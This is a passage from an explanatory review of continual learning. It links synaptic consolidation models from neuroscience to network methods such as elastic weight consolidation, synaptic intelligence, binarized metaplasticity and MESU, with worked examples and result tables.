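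Li and colleagues suggest testing people by showing them the same picture again at steadily longer intervals. If memories decay as 1/√t, recognition should stay about equally good, but if they decay exponentially or as 1/t, it should soon fall to chance. The test would measure forgetting in the whole memory system, so it could not separate the effects of synaptic consolidation from those of replay between brain areas.

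### Which parts have known molecules

The best-supported parts of these models, all measured in hippocampal slices, are the early and late phases, the late phase's need for new proteins, and the short period in which one input can rescue a change at another. Researchers know less about which molecules are responsible. Clopath et al. and Barrett et al. both cite evidence that the enzyme CaMKII helps to signal the tag for potentiation in some dendrites of hippocampal neurons. Both name another enzyme, PKMζ, as a candidate for the captured protein that maintains the change. Barrett et al. knew of no specific protein with this role in late depression.

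Researchers have now identified many possible captured proteins, including enzymes that reorganise and stabilise the actin filaments inside spines, according to the 2026 review *The how and why for multiple forms of hippocampal LTP*. Clopath and colleagues speculate that their long-term variable could represent PKMζ activity or a self-maintaining cluster of receptors, but they argue that the model works the same way whatever the molecule.

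The hidden beakers have no established biological counterparts. Fusi suggests that they could represent the concentrations of chemicals in the synapse, with a two-state molecular switch as the slowest variable. Benna and Fusi also allow that the slower variables could lie in other neurons or brain areas, with replay in place of the pipes. Their equations would then partly describe systems consolidation, and a neocortical synapse might not contain the whole chain.

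## Network experiments: protecting important weights with a penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) from probability theory rather than from a model of complex synapses. The penalty greatly reduced forgetting in their tests. But later work found that its estimates of each weight's importance are cruder than the theory implies, and that rival methods with quite different rationales measure much the same thing.

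### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the weights that are most probable given the data. Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability of each setting of the weights before some data arrive, and combines it with how well that setting predicts the data. The result is the posterior, the probability afterwards. When a network learns task B after task A, the posterior from A can serve as the prior for B:

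log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A)

A and B stand for the two tasks' data. The first term on the right is the loss on B with its sign reversed. The last term is the same for every θ, so it doesn't affect which weights are best. The middle term contains all the information A provides about the weights, so a network that could store this term exactly would never need A again.

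For a real network this posterior is too complicated to calculate, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the weights θ* that training on A produced. This replacement, known as the Laplace approximation, is justified because θ* lies at the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, where the slope is zero, and a smooth valley is roughly parabolic near its bottom. The steeper the valley's sides, the less the weights can change without fitting A's data worse.

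A full description of the valley requires a matrix with a number for every pair of weights, or 250 billion numbers for a network of 500,000 weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, one number per weight, as though each weight affected the loss independently of the others.

The remaining numbers come from the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight:

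Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ)/∂θᵢ)²

The average runs over A's inputs x and over labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. If the predictions match the true probabilities of the labels, Fᵢ equals the curvature of the loss. Fᵢ is never negative, and computing it requires only first derivatives, which the training algorithm can already calculate.

The loss for task B then becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

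where λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. In the strict derivation, the number of A's examples takes the place of λ, but in practice researchers tune it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights.

### The algorithm

EWC takes four steps:

1. Train the network on task A in the usual way and save the final weights θ*.
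2. Pass examples from A through the network again and average the squared gradients to find Fᵢ for each weight.
3. Discard A's data and train on B with the penalty added to the loss.
4. Calculate the importance of each weight for B, and add it to the penalty before training on the next task.

In the third step, each update to a weight becomes

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η[∂L_B/∂θᵢ + λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)]

The second term in the brackets grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and the weight settles where this term balances the slope of B's loss. No weight is completely frozen, and one with Fᵢ near zero can move almost freely. The second and fourth steps happen at a task boundary, when one task ends and the next begins, so the algorithm needs a signal that the task has changed.

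The method also requires a good solution for B close to the one for A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues think this is likely in a large network, because many different settings of its weights give the same performance.

### An example with two weights

Suppose that a network has only two weights. Task A is best at (1, 1), where its loss has a curvature of 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Task B is best at (−1, −1), with a curvature of 1 for both. Each loss is half the squared distance from the minimum, weighted by these curvatures:

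L_A = ½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²]

L_B = ½[(θ₁ + 1)² + (θ₂ + 1)²]

Plain training on B moves both weights to −1, which raises the loss on A from 0 to 20.2. With EWC and λ = 1, the first weight settles at 0.82, the solution of (θ₁ + 1) + 10(θ₁ − 1) = 0. Replacing 10 with 0.1 gives −0.82 for the second weight. A uniform penalty with the same average stiffness, 5.05, leaves both weights at 0.67.

| Training on B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total |
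|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (−1, −1) | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Uniform penalty | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.55 | 2.79 | 3.34 |
| EWC | (0.82, −0.82) | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |

EWC does better on both tasks than the uniform penalty because it holds the first weight firmly in place and lets the second change. Tuning the uniform penalty would not help, since a stiffness of 5.05 already gives its lowest total. EWC's total of 2.00 is the lowest any method could reach, including joint training on both tasks.

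This perfect result depends on the two weights having separate effects. If two inputs always carry the same signal, as in the earlier example, only the sum of their weights matters. Suppose that A's loss is ½ × 10(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)² and that B is best at (3, −1). Moving from (1, 1) to (3, −1) keeps the sum at 2, so both losses could be zero. But EWC uses a separate curvature of 10 for each weight, so it penalizes any change to either one. It stops at (1.18, 0.82), where the loss on B has fallen only from 4 to 3.31. A penalty based on the full matrix of curvatures would have let the weights move in opposite directions.

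### Permuted digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of the digit images in a different fixed order. For a fully connected network, every task is as hard as ordinary MNIST but needs a different solution. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 units on three of these tasks, making 20 passes through the data for each task.

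Under plain training, accuracy on the first task dropped when training on the second began, and fell further with more training and a third task. A uniform penalty on all the weights preserved accuracy on the first task much better, but restricted the network too much for it to learn the second well. With EWC, the network learned the second task well and stayed accurate on the first, much as in the two-weight example.

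A second experiment used more tasks and compared EWC with dropout, which switches off random units during training. In earlier studies, dropout had worked reasonably well on no more than two permutations. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 combinations of training settings and stopped training early when the average error across tasks began to rise. As tasks accumulated, error still grew more with dropout than with EWC, where it rose only modestly.

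They also tested whether different tasks depended on different weights, by comparing the Fisher information for pairs of tasks in a network with six hidden layers. When two tasks differed only in a small central square of shuffled pixels, they relied on similar weights throughout the network. When almost the whole image was shuffled, they relied on different weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output, where both tasks used the same ten digit labels. A network with EWC can therefore end up with partly separate sets of weights, even though the method does not assign tasks to particular weights. Penalising changes to weights that matter for old tasks pushes new learning towards other weights, so stabilisation and separation are less distinct in networks than in the experiments on dendritic branches.

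### Ten Atari games

The second set of experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. The agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the future score that each action will bring. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten sets of ten games at random from 19 Atari games that such a network could learn to play at human level on its own. They trained the agent on one game at a time, in random order, and returned to each game several times. They repeated the experiment four times for each set.

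Each game contributed between 0 (random play) and 1 (human level or better), so the maximum total was 10. With plain training, the agent never learned to play more than one game at a time, and its total stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned to play several, but its total was lower than that of ten separately trained networks.

The agent had considerable help besides the penalty. Its network had about four times as many weights as the standard one. It also used a separate set of statistical models to recognise which game was on the screen, and added a new model when none of the existing ones explained the images well. Giving the agent the correct game label instead improved its total score only modestly, so the recognition worked well.

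Each unit in the network also had a separate bias (a number added to its input) and gain (a number that multiplied the result) for each game. A gain near zero would effectively switch off a unit for one game, so these parameters could in principle produce some of the effect of the context-dependent gating that Masse and colleagues later proposed.

The agent also kept a separate replay buffer of recent experience for each game it recognised. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the buffers to support learning within a game, on a shorter time scale, and EWC to preserve skills across games, on a longer one. They had rejected replay as a way to preserve large numbers of tasks, but their Atari system still relied on some stored data.

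The test was easier because the agent revisited games instead of learning each one only once. The totals with and without EWC began to diverge when the agent returned to games that the penalty already protected, and this protection started only after 20 million frames of a game. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not report removing the game-specific parameters or the separate buffers, so the experiment shows that EWC works as part of this system, but not how well it would work without these aids.

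### Weights that the estimate misses

Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that EWC performed worse than ten separate networks partly because it used the Fisher information to measure each weight's importance. To test this measure, they trained an agent on a single game and added random noise to its weights. If Fᵢ measures importance well, noise that falls mainly on weights with low Fᵢ should do less damage than noise spread evenly. This was the case whichever game the agent had learned.

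Kirkpatrick and colleagues then restricted the noise to directions in which the Fisher information was zero. This noise did as much damage to the agent's play as the noise that fell mainly on low-importance weights, although according to the estimate it should have had no effect. The estimate therefore understated the importance of some weights, which they considered probably the chief limitation of their method.

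One likely cause is that the Fisher information captures only the effect of very small changes to the final weights. Many networks use units that output zero unless their total input is positive. If a unit stays off for every example of the old task, a tiny change to one of its incoming weights has no effect, so that weight's estimated importance is zero. A larger change could turn the unit on and alter the network's output.

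### Synaptic intelligence

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, proposed that each weight should estimate its importance while the network is learning, instead of in a separate step at the end. When a weight changes by a small amount Δθₖ, the loss changes by about gₖΔθₖ, where gₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adding up these amounts over the whole of training gives the weight's share of the improvement:

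ωₖ = −Σ gₖΔθₖ

The shares of all the weights add up to the total fall in the loss. Synaptic intelligence (SI) then divides each share by the square of the distance dₖ that the weight moved between the start and end of the task:

Ωₖ = ωₖ/(dₖ² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero when a weight has hardly moved. For later tasks, the penalty is c Σ Ωₖ(θₖ − θ*ₖ)². Here θ* now means the weights at the end of the latest completed task, each Ωₖ is a sum over all earlier tasks, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty.

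Dividing by the squared distance turns a weight's share of the improvement into a measure of curvature. In the two-weight example, suppose training on A starts at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 1). The first weight's share of the improvement is 5 and the second's is 0.05. Both moved a distance of 1, so (ignoring ξ) their importances are also 5 and 0.05, which are half the curvatures. With c = 1, the penalty is the same as EWC's with λ = 1. If the first weight had started at −1, its share and its squared distance would both be four times as large, so its importance would still be 5.

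The method is local because each weight needs only its own gradient, its own changes and a few stored numbers. It requires no second pass through the data. However, the gradient depends on the rest of the network, and the method requires known task boundaries, where it updates the importances and resets the running totals to zero.

Zenke and colleagues tested SI on split MNIST, with separate outputs for each pair of digits. After training on all five pairs, networks without SI performed at chance on the first two, while networks with SI had lost only a little accuracy. On ten permuted MNIST tasks, SI did about as well as EWC and only slightly worse than joint training.

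They also used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories. A network learned all of CIFAR-10 and then five groups of ten categories from CIFAR-100. SI improved the final accuracy on every task except the last. On the five later tasks, the network with SI also matched or beat new networks trained on one task each, so what it had retained seems to have helped it learn from the smaller sets of examples.

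As with EWC, protection seemed to divide the weights between tasks. Without protection, the weights in the second hidden layer that contributed most to one permuted MNIST task tended to contribute most to others. With protection, the contributions were largely uncorrelated between tasks. But ωₖ measures contribution by how much a weight's changes improved performance, and a protected weight changes little. A later task could therefore still use a protected weight without giving it a high ωₖ.

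### Importance without labels

*Memory Aware Synapses* (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, MAS, that measures how strongly each weight affects the network's output, regardless of whether the output is right. For each example, MAS calculates how fast the squared length of the output vector changes with the weight, and then it averages the absolute values over the examples. This needs no labels, so the importances can be updated after training. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera that always sees the same conditions, so its network could safely forget how to handle others. They also describe a version that treats each layer separately, in which a weight's importance is the average product of the activities of the two units it connects. This resembles Hebb's rule that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

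### Three or more tasks

EWC's penalty follows directly from the approximations when there are two tasks. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues said the network could have either a separate penalty for each old task or a single combined one. Their description of the Atari agent suggests separate penalties, each centred on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, a note that PNAS published in 2018, objected that separate penalties count the earliest tasks more than once.

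The problem appears even with a single weight. Let tasks A, B and C have their minima at 0, 2 and 4, all with a curvature of 1. Training on A takes the weight to 0. Training on B with a penalty centred on 0 then takes it to 1. If training on C uses one penalty centred on 0 for A and another centred on 1 for B, the weight settles at 1.67, whereas joint training on all three tasks would put it at 2. The result is too close to A's minimum because A is counted twice, once through its own penalty and again through B's, whose centre A had already influenced.

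Huszár showed that applying the Laplace approximation consistently gives a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the importances from all earlier tasks added together. In the example, this penalty has a stiffness of 2 and a centre of 1, and the weight settles at the correct value, 2. A single penalty also needs a fixed amount of storage, however many tasks there are. Separate penalties can still be useful for revisiting old data, and Huszár gave a formula that corrects their centres. In the example, the formula moves the centre of B's penalty from 1 to B's own minimum, 2.

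In a 2018 reply, the DeepMind team defended its penalty on practical grounds, describing it in the title as "empirically effective". The two positions are compatible, since a penalty can work well without following from the theory. Huszár also pointed out that giving later tasks a larger λ can partly offset the bias, so experiments that tune λ for each task might never reveal it.

Both forms remain in use. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, says that Huszár's version is theoretically sounder and performed better in tests. SI used a single centre from the start. But van de Ven and colleagues used separate penalties in their 2022 comparison of methods, and so does *SLE-FNO* (2026), which concerns continual learning in networks called Fourier neural operators. It notes that storing importances for every task takes more memory, and that large values can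 make later tasks slower or harder to learn.

### What the importance measures compute

EWC, SI and MAS are based on different ideas about what makes a weight important, but Benzing found that they produce closely related scores. For SI, this is because of a shortcut in its calculation, which uses the same small random batch of training examples both to change a weight and to measure how much the change helped. The gradient estimated from a batch is noisy, and using the batch twice makes the change look more helpful than it was.

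Suppose the true gradient is 1 and the noise is +3 or −3 with equal probability, so the batch gradient is 4 or −2. With a step size of 1, the weight changes by −4 or +2. To first order, the resulting decrease in the true loss is 1 × 4 = 4 or 1 × (−2) = −2, an average of 1. But SI multiplies the noisy gradient by itself and gets 16 or 4, an average of 10, which is too high by 9, the variance of the noise.

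Zenke and colleagues had expected noise to inflate the importances, and recommended a smaller c to compensate. Benzing found that on permuted MNIST the excess was five to six times as large as the part SI was supposed to measure. Surprisingly, this excess made the method work. Benzing built one version of SI that used only the excess, and another that removed it by calculating the gradient from a second, independent batch.

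| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST, average accuracy | Split CIFAR, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, excess only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, excess removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher information | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher information (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The excess works because, like the Fisher information, it consists mostly of squared gradients. Adam, the training algorithm that Zenke and colleagues used, divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. The sum that SI records is therefore roughly proportional to that square root, and so to the square root of the Fisher information.

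Benzing reached the same result for MAS with a different argument. When a network classifies its training images confidently, MAS is close to the average size of the gradient, which tends to be proportional to the square root of the average squared gradient. In the experiments, the correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher information was about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and almost 1 on split CIFAR.

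As this account predicted, SI performed worse with large batches, which contain less noise. With 2,048 examples per batch, its accuracy on split CIFAR fell to 70.0%, while Benzing's method, which approximates the Fisher information better for large batches, reached 74.4%.

Taking the square root makes protection more even. Curvatures of 10 and 0.1 differ by a factor of 100, but their square roots differ by a factor of 10. Benzing knew of no theoretical reason to prefer the square root in this setting. The square root performs about as well as the Fisher information itself, which suggests that these tests require only a rough idea of which weights matter. The tests cannot show that any of the three measures is the right one.

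### How to calculate the Fisher information

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not say exactly how they calculated the Fisher information, and the details affect the results. One of several papers to address the question, *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), reports that Kirkpatrick's team used the "true" version, in which the labels come from the network's predictions. Huszár's derivation uses the "empirical" version, which takes the correct labels from the data. So does *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), a recent application of EWC.

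The two versions can differ greatly for examples that the network has learned well. Take a network with one weight that gives the correct label of a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.99, for an input of 1. In a standard model of this kind (logistic regression), the gradient has a size of 0.01 for the correct label and 0.99 for the wrong one. The true Fisher information weights the two squared gradients by their probabilities:

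0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099

The empirical version uses only the correct label and gives 0.01² = 0.0001, about a hundredth as much. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, identifies this as a flaw. Examples that the network handles well add almost nothing to the importances, although later training can still make the network forget them.

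Many popular programs introduce a further error by averaging or adding a batch's gradients before squaring them, because this is faster than handling each example separately. If one example has a gradient of +1 and another −1, squaring each gives an average of 1, but adding them first gives 0. The weight then appears unimportant even though both examples depend on it.

Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared these options over 30 runs, always telling the network which task it faced. On split MNIST, every version of EWC reached about 99% with its best λ, compared with 85.4% without a penalty. The harder split CIFAR-10 test, with five pairs of categories, showed differences:

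| Calculation | Accuracy on split CIFAR-10 | Training time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| True Fisher, all examples | 84.9% | 972 |
| True Fisher, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| One label sampled from the predictions | 83.8% | 817 |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.3% | 817 |
| Empirical Fisher, whole batches | 83.4% | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.5% | 627 |

Even the crudest calculation gained almost 14 percentage points over plain training, and the exact one added about 1.5 more. Using the exact formula on 500 examples kept most of that advantage with almost no more computation than the batch shortcut. The choice of λ could matter more, because on split MNIST the batch version needed a value orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. A researcher who copies λ from a paper that used a different calculation may therefore get a much weaker EWC, which could make a new method look better than it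 is.

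## Network experiments: cascade-like synapses in deep networks

Cascade and beaker synapses consolidate continuously, using only the changes that each synapse undergoes, so they don't need the end-of-task signal that elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence require. They also work over many time scales at once, whereas Zenke and Laborieux point out that synaptic intelligence consolidates on the scale of a single task. These properties would suit a machine whose surroundings change gradually, without clear boundaries between tasks. Researchers have reduced forgetting in deep networks with synapses of this kind, but mostly on small problems and often only after altering the original models.

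### Why the theory does not transfer directly

Calculations of memory lifetime assume that changes to a synapse are independent and balanced between increases and decreases, but training on one task can push a weight the same way many times in a row. With the beaker model's 1/√t decay, 10,000 random changes of +1 or −1 would typically leave a synapse's strength about 3 units from its resting level. If all 10,000 changes went the same way, it would be about 200 units away, and the slow beakers that should preserve older memories would fill up with changes from the new task.

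Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2020), in *Synaptic Metaplasticity in Binarized Neural Networks*, encountered this problem when they applied Benna and Fusi's rule directly to their networks. The rule did not preserve earlier tasks properly, which they attributed to the correlations between updates.

### Beaker synapses in a reinforcement learner

Christos Kaplanis, Murray Shanahan and Claudia Clopath had more success with the same model in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*. Their first agent moved around a grid of 100 squares and used a table, not a neural network, to store the future reward it expected from each action in each square. The reward switched between opposite corners every 10,000 episodes. When they replaced each number in the table with a chain of three beakers, the agent relearned the route to a corner much faster after the reward returned there, because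 the slower beakers still held high values around that corner and these flowed back into the first beaker.

A deep network is a harder test than a table. In a table, preserving a number preserves the behaviour that depends on it, but in a deep network every action depends on many weights at once. The researchers trained a deep Q-network alternately on Cart-Pole, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and Catcher, where it moves a paddle to catch falling objects. They switched tasks every 20,000 episodes, for 40 periods in all. Each weight had a chain of 30 variables, the slowest of which had a time scale longer than the whole experiment.

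After every switch, they measured how long the agent took to reach an average score of 450 out of 500 in Cart-Pole, or 10 out of about 14 in Catcher. They compared this agent with ordinary networks trained at several learning rates, in case beaker synapses forgot less only because they learned more slowly. The ordinary networks all learned Cart-Pole at first, but after training on Catcher they relearned it with great difficulty or not at all. The network with beaker synapses relearned Cart-Pole quickly every time. It was sometimes slower to learn Catcher in the first few periods, but later it relearned that task faster than any ordinary network. It also relearned at least as fast as an ordinary network with periods of 2,500 to 160,000 episodes.

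Relearning time is a weaker test than retention. An agent could fail at the old task immediately after a switch and still do well on this measure by recovering quickly, like the networks French described. Each task also had its own gains and biases, as in DeepMind's Atari agent, so the network had a signal identifying the task even though its synapses received no signal when the task changed. The two tasks also alternated many times, so their effects on a weight may have partly balanced. This could explain why the beaker model worked here but not in Laborieux and colleagues' experiments, where each task came only once.

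Forgetting can also occur within a single task. Reinforcement learners usually train on random samples from a replay buffer, because consecutive experiences are too alike. In another experiment, the researchers removed the buffer and trained on each new experience as it arrived. No ordinary network learned Cart-Pole and stayed good at it, while the network with beaker synapses mastered it in most runs. The researchers suggest that once an agent balances the pole well, it stops seeing steeply tilted poles and forgets how to recover from them. In Catcher, objects fall from random positions, so the agent's experience stays varied. Ordinary networks learned that task without a buffer slightly faster than the network with beaker synapses did.

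Training took 1.5 to 2 times as long with the beaker synapses. In early trials on Atari games, the researchers had difficulty getting larger networks with these synapses to perform as well as ordinary ones, and had not yet investigated why. In 2024, Zenke and Laborieux still considered it an open question whether the approach would work on harder problems.

### Preserving behaviour instead of weights

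Even a perfect memory for individual weights might not preserve a skill. A small change to some weights can transform what an agent does, while a large change to others may make no difference. Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, redesigned the beaker model to deal with this. They showed that its equations are equivalent to gradient descent on the usual loss plus a penalty:

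½ Σ gₖ‖Uₖ − Uₖ₊₁‖²

Here Uₖ lists the level of beaker k for every weight in the network, and gₖ is the pipe width, as before. The penalty grows with the distance between the lists for neighbouring beakers.

Each list contains one number per weight, so it defines a complete network. Kaplanis and colleagues therefore replaced the distance between weights with a measure of how differently two networks would act in the same situation. One visible network controls the agent, and behind it is a chain of seven hidden networks. Each network in the chain is penalised four times as strongly for changing its behaviour as the one before it. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, this scheme would allow one weight to grow while another with an interchangeable effect shrinks to compensate, without any penalty.

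The experiments with policy consolidation used simulated bodies that learn to move. In some, the task switched between two versions every million time steps. One pair of tasks used humanoids with different leg sizes. None of the comparison agents learned to control both, while the agent with policy consolidation kept improving on each. In another test, agents learned a form of sumo wrestling by fighting copies of themselves. The final agent with policy consolidation beat almost all its earlier versions, whereas several comparison agents lost to many of theirs. It had only a marginal advantage over the best comparison agent. The comparison agents all used versions of proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, so the experiments do not show whether policy consolidation works better than elastic weight consolidation or the original beaker synapses.

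It is also unclear how the hidden networks preserve a skill. When Kaplanis and colleagues let each network control a humanoid, even the slowest performed much worse soon after training had switched to the other body, so the slow networks did not simply store working copies of the old skill. They still mattered, because reducing the longest time scale harmed learning much more than covering the same range with fewer networks.

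### Two-valued weights with a hidden history

Laborieux and colleagues started from binarized networks, which already resemble the cascade model. Every weight in a binarized network is either +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy. Gradient descent cannot adjust such a weight gradually, so during training each weight is the sign of a hidden number. The algorithm calculates the gradient using the two-valued weights but applies the updates to the hidden numbers.

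Once a hidden number is positive, increasing it further has no effect on the network's output, so the gradient keeps pushing it up as long as a positive weight is still better for the task. A large hidden number means that training has pushed persistently in one direction, which turns out to be a good sign that the weight is important.

An example with a single weight w, which can be +1 or −1, shows why. Suppose the loss is ½(w − a)², where the ideal value a is greater than 1, so the better available weight is +1. At that weight, each training step adds η(a − 1) to the hidden number, and flipping the weight to −1 would raise the loss by 2a. If a = 1.5, the hidden number grows by 0.5η per step and flipping the weight would raise the loss by 3. If a = 3, these values are 2η and 6. The hidden number therefore grows faster when flipping the weight would raise the loss more. Laborieux and colleagues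 proved a general version of this result for weights with independent effects. In a network trained on MNIST, they also found that flipping weights with larger hidden numbers did more damage.

Ordinary binarized networks nevertheless forget as badly as other networks. *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks* (2021), a shorter paper on the same method, explains that the protection from a hidden number grows only in proportion to its size, whereas in the cascade model it grows exponentially with depth. The remedy is to multiply any update that would move a hidden number h towards zero by

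f = 1 − tanh²(mh)

where m sets the strength of the protection. With m = 1.35, the factor f is 1 when h is 0, about 0.24 when h is 1 and about 0.018 when h is 2. Updates away from zero keep their full size. Weights that have repeatedly switched sign stay near zero and remain free to learn new tasks.

Laborieux and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,096 units on six permuted MNIST tasks in turn, and then tested them on all six:

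| Method | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on last task | Average over six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.2% | 97.4% | 24.3% |
| EWC importances, randomly shuffled among weights | 29.0% | 96.8% | 45.1% |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth for each new task | 71.1% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
| EWC | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Hidden-number rule | 96.9% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

The poor result with shuffled importances shows that it matters which weights a method protects. Slowing all learning equally preserved more than shuffling did, but much less than protecting the weights selected as important.

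The hidden-number rule equalled EWC here without a penalty or a separate calculation of importance. But with up to ten tasks, EWC made better use of limited space, especially in small networks. The test also relied on some task information, because each task had its own settings for normalising the signals between layers and the network had to be given the right ones.

The rule depends on two-valued weights. When Laborieux and colleagues applied it to a network with ordinary weights, the network could not keep more than three tasks above 90% accuracy. An ordinary weight stops changing when it reaches its best value, which may be small even if the weight is important. The size of a hidden number does not directly affect the output, so it can record how important the corresponding two-valued weight is.

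With the hidden-number rule, a full network keeps its old tasks but has trouble learning the newest one. Laborieux and colleagues also built a version with several hidden variables per weight, connected like a chain of beakers, and adjusted the flow between them to suit binarized networks. This version learned the latest of ten tasks best and gradually forgot the earliest. It is closer to Benna and Fusi's theory but has more equations and more settings to tune.

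Streamed data gave a cleaner test of learning without task boundaries, because the normalisation settings stayed the same throughout. Laborieux and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing, into 60 sets of 1,000 images and trained on each set in turn. The protected network did as well as an ordinary binarized network trained on all the images at once. On CIFAR-10, divided into 20 sets of 2,500 photographs, it did better than an unprotected network but was less accurate than a network trained on all the photographs at once. Every set of clothing images contained all ten categories, so consecutive sets differed much less than separate tasks would.

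### Uncertainty as a learning rate

Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, found a way to protect ordinary weights without task boundaries. Some of them had worked on the binarized networks. In their method, metaplasticity from synaptic uncertainty (MESU), each weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents how uncertain its value is. To make a prediction, the network draws its weights at random from these distributions several times and combines the results. Training changes the mean by

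Δμ = −σ² ∂C/∂μ + (σ²/(Nσ₀²))(μ₀ − μ)

where C is the average loss over the random draws, and μ₀ and σ₀ describe a weight before any data have provided information about it. In the first term, σ² replaces the usual step size η, so uncertain weights change quickly and well-established ones slowly. The second term pulls the mean back towards μ₀, so information that new data do not renew gradually fades. N is the memory window, roughly the number of recent batches whose information the network should retain.

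A similar rule changes σ. If the data stay the same for long enough, the variance settles at

σ² = 1/(NH + 1/σ₀²)

H is the curvature of the loss for that weight, which the Fisher information in elastic weight consolidation also estimates. If N is 1,000 and σ₀² is 1, a weight with a curvature of 1 has a final variance of about 0.001. With a curvature of 0.01 the variance is about 0.09, and with no curvature it stays at 1. Updates to an important weight may therefore be a thousand times smaller than updates to an irrelevant one.

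Elastic weight consolidation pulls an important weight back after it has moved, while MESU makes important weights move less. MESU's only pull is towards a blank state, which prevents what Bonnet and colleagues call catastrophic remembering, where uncertainty keeps shrinking until the network can hardly learn anything new.

They derived the fading from Bayes' rule by removing the oldest batch's evidence each time a new batch arrives. The network does not store the old batch, so they assume it contributed an equal share of the evidence in the window. This assumption may be inaccurate when tasks differ in size or difficulty.

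The longest test used a sequence of 200 permuted MNIST tasks and a network with only 50 hidden units. MESU averaged 91.4% accuracy on the recent tasks within its memory window, compared with 88.5% for a version of EWC that knew the task boundaries and 87.0% for synaptic intelligence. A closely related Bayesian method without fading became so rigid that it reached only about 70% accuracy on new tasks. A version of EWC that treated every example as a separate task forgot severely. MESU deliberately lets old tasks fade, so its average does not show that the small network remembered all 200.

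Bonnet and colleagues also trained a deeper network on CIFAR-10 and then on ten groups of categories from CIFAR-100. When the tasks were presented in sequence, MESU had higher average accuracy than EWC and synaptic intelligence. The researchers then divided each task into as many as 16 parts and cycled through the tasks, one part at a time. EWC and synaptic intelligence became much less accurate because they treated the end of each part as a task boundary, while MESU remained accurate. However, each task had its own outputs, so the network did not have to identify which task an image belonged to.

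In a test with photographs of animals, networks learned to recognise five families, such as cats, from one species of each family at a time. After three rounds with different species, a network trained with MESU still classified 93% of the first set correctly, compared with 72% for an ordinary network. It also classified 74% of images of species it had not yet seen correctly, compared with 65%. Its uncertainty estimates could distinguish whales, which belonged to none of the five families, from the animals it had learned.

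MESU's repeated random draws take a lot of computation in very large networks. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) adapts MESU to weights of +1 and −1, where each weight has a probability of being positive instead of a mean and a standard deviation. The memory window involves the same trade-off, because a short window makes the network forget sooner and a very long one can make it rigid.

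### Updating parts of a network at different speeds

A network can also have several time scales without any hidden variables in its synapses, if some parts learn more often than others. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), from Google, develops this idea for transformers, the networks behind most large language models. In a transformer, attention combines information from the text being processed, while other layers, called feedforward blocks, store knowledge from training. These blocks normally stop changing when training ends.

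The Google team replaced each feedforward block with a "continuum memory system", a chain of blocks that keep learning, some at short intervals and others at long ones. When a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it. In some versions, the slowest level also learns the starting state of the faster blocks, through which they can recover lost knowledge.

This only loosely resembles the flow from slow beakers to fast ones, because the variables in a beaker chain all belong to one synapse, whereas each block has its own weights and does a different part of the calculation. The system also does not estimate which individual weights are important. A slow block adds up the updates from its whole interval, so with the same learning rate its weights may change about as much as a fast block's, in fewer and larger steps.

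Behrouz and colleagues draw on neuroscience mainly for the general idea of several time scales. They cite Frey and Morris's work on synaptic tagging and Goto and colleagues' experiments as evidence that memories consolidate in stages, and they compare their update intervals to brain waves of different frequencies. They do not cite the cascade model, Benna and Fusi's theory or Kaplanis and colleagues' experiments. The blocks in their model learn by gradient-based updates on a schedule.

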